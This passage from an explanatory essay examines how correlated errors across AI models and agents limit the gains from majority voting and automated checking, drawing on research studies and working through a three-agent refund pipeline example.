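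One move in the million-step run came close to this. It took 18 votes because many answers misread which disk was on top of a peg. The two wrong answers that the paper prints make the same illegal move but describe the resulting position differently, so the system treated them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted those votes together. Before the full run, the group had sampled 10,000 moves twice and found none that failed both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each sample would contain only about ten errors, so this result is compatible with up to a 26% chance that a failed move fails again.

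Software engineers had already tried voting among separately written programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Individually, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. For example, more than one student checked for only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points form a straight line.

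Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They accepted 48 programs, which the agents wrote in three programming languages using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on an average of 387 inputs and a group of three on 131, and 68% of possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once. A requirement set by multiplying the programs' separate failure rates would therefore have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

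Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates aviation demands, testing cannot show that separately written programs fail independently.

Language models share many errors even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may get worse as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

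*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6. At 0.77, three models count as about 1.2. Telling a model to use a different strategy on each attempt seems an obvious way to lower the correlation, but it didn't help on the competition mathematics problems in that paper. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits a thousand voters to the value of about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates.

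A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested 28 models as checkers by having them approve or reject items including facts, mathematical solutions and computer programs. Models from different families had error correlations of about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and an average of 0.84, so asking again hardly helped. In a simple version of their mathematical model with a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely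 many agents that are each right 99% of the time is still wrong 0.13% of the time, or about 1,300 times over a million steps.

Repeated answers from one model probably worked on the puzzle because its errors there were mostly slips that didn't recur on the next attempt. In Li and Hai's tests, the models more often got the facts or the reasoning wrong, and they repeated those mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in numerical estimates. One model's repeated estimates varied independently around its average for each question, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. More votes remove the random variation but leave the shared error. An organisation can find out which kind of error its agent makes by running it several times on cases with known answers and counting how often it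 repeats the same mistake.

### Agents that see their own mistakes

Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

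To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When those answers contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect on turn 100, so the length of the conversation was not their main problem. The more wrong answers the group inserted, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were just as susceptible. The group suggests that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

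The versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reasoning models also managed much longer tasks. Without reasoning, models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made a mistake on about one step in 10,000.

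These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task. The same effect may explain the more recent decline within runs in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, but so could long conversations. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled this effect.

For models without reasoning, showing them less of their own history worked best. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checking used up the limited amount of text they can process at once, and their accuracy later fell more sharply. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved and often made mistakes while checking. The million-step system kept the history short by giving each move to a new agent. That agent could not see how earlier ones had gone wrong, so it could not pick up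 their bad habits, but it would still have inherited a wrong position unless a check had caught the error first.

### Three agents that each meet a 99% limit

Suppose the online shop splits its refund work among three agents. The first finds the order, the second decides the amount and the third issues the payment. Each succeeds on 99% of its tasks, the minimum required. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the refund, the chain succeeds 97.0% of the time (0.99³). It therefore fails about three times as often as the requirement allows. Each agent would need to succeed about 99.67% of the time for the chain to reach 99%.

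The true figure could be lower, because testers may have measured the second agent on tidy order records, while the first agent passes on abbreviated notes. If that lowers the second agent's success rate to 97%, the chain's rate falls to 95%. Each agent should therefore be tested on the real output of the one before it, and the shop should set its limit for the finished refund.

Checks can restore the 99%, but two checks between the agents are not enough. Even if both caught every error, the last agent would still fail 1% of the time, which is the whole error allowance. With a third check before the money leaves, each check has to catch about 67% of errors.

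Suppose each check is a second agent, also right 99% of the time, that repeats the step, and a person correctly settles any disagreement. An error gets through only if both agents are wrong. Applying Li and Hai's correlations to this case gives the following estimates:

| Checking agent | Errors caught | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.0% |
| The same model again (correlation 0.84) | 57% | 98.7% |
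| A model from another family (0.6) | 81% | 99.4% |
| A fully independent agent | 99% | 99.97% |

Only the last two meet the limit. At the median correlation of 1.00, asking the same model again would catch no errors. These estimates use correlations from harder tasks, so the shop should test its checker with planted errors, as it would a human reviewer. Checking also creates work, since an agent using a model from another family would disagree with the first on about 5% of refunds, sending roughly 480 cases a day to a person.

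Measured gains from panels of AI checkers are often small. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Letting the judges debate was worse, and no debate beat its strongest member alone. Li and Hai got a larger gain by changing how many votes a panel needed to approve something. Setting that number by the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections cut losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for correlated errors brought the total reduction to 16%. For the shop, this could mean requiring one approval for a $20 refund and approval from every checker for a $200 refund.

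A check is more likely to be independent if it uses information the agent didn't produce. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without such outside evidence. In the refund chain, a few lines of code could compare the proposed payment with the order total and the customer's earlier refunds. A misread policy or a persuasive customer wouldn't affect this comparison, though the code couldn't judge whether a kettle arrived broken.
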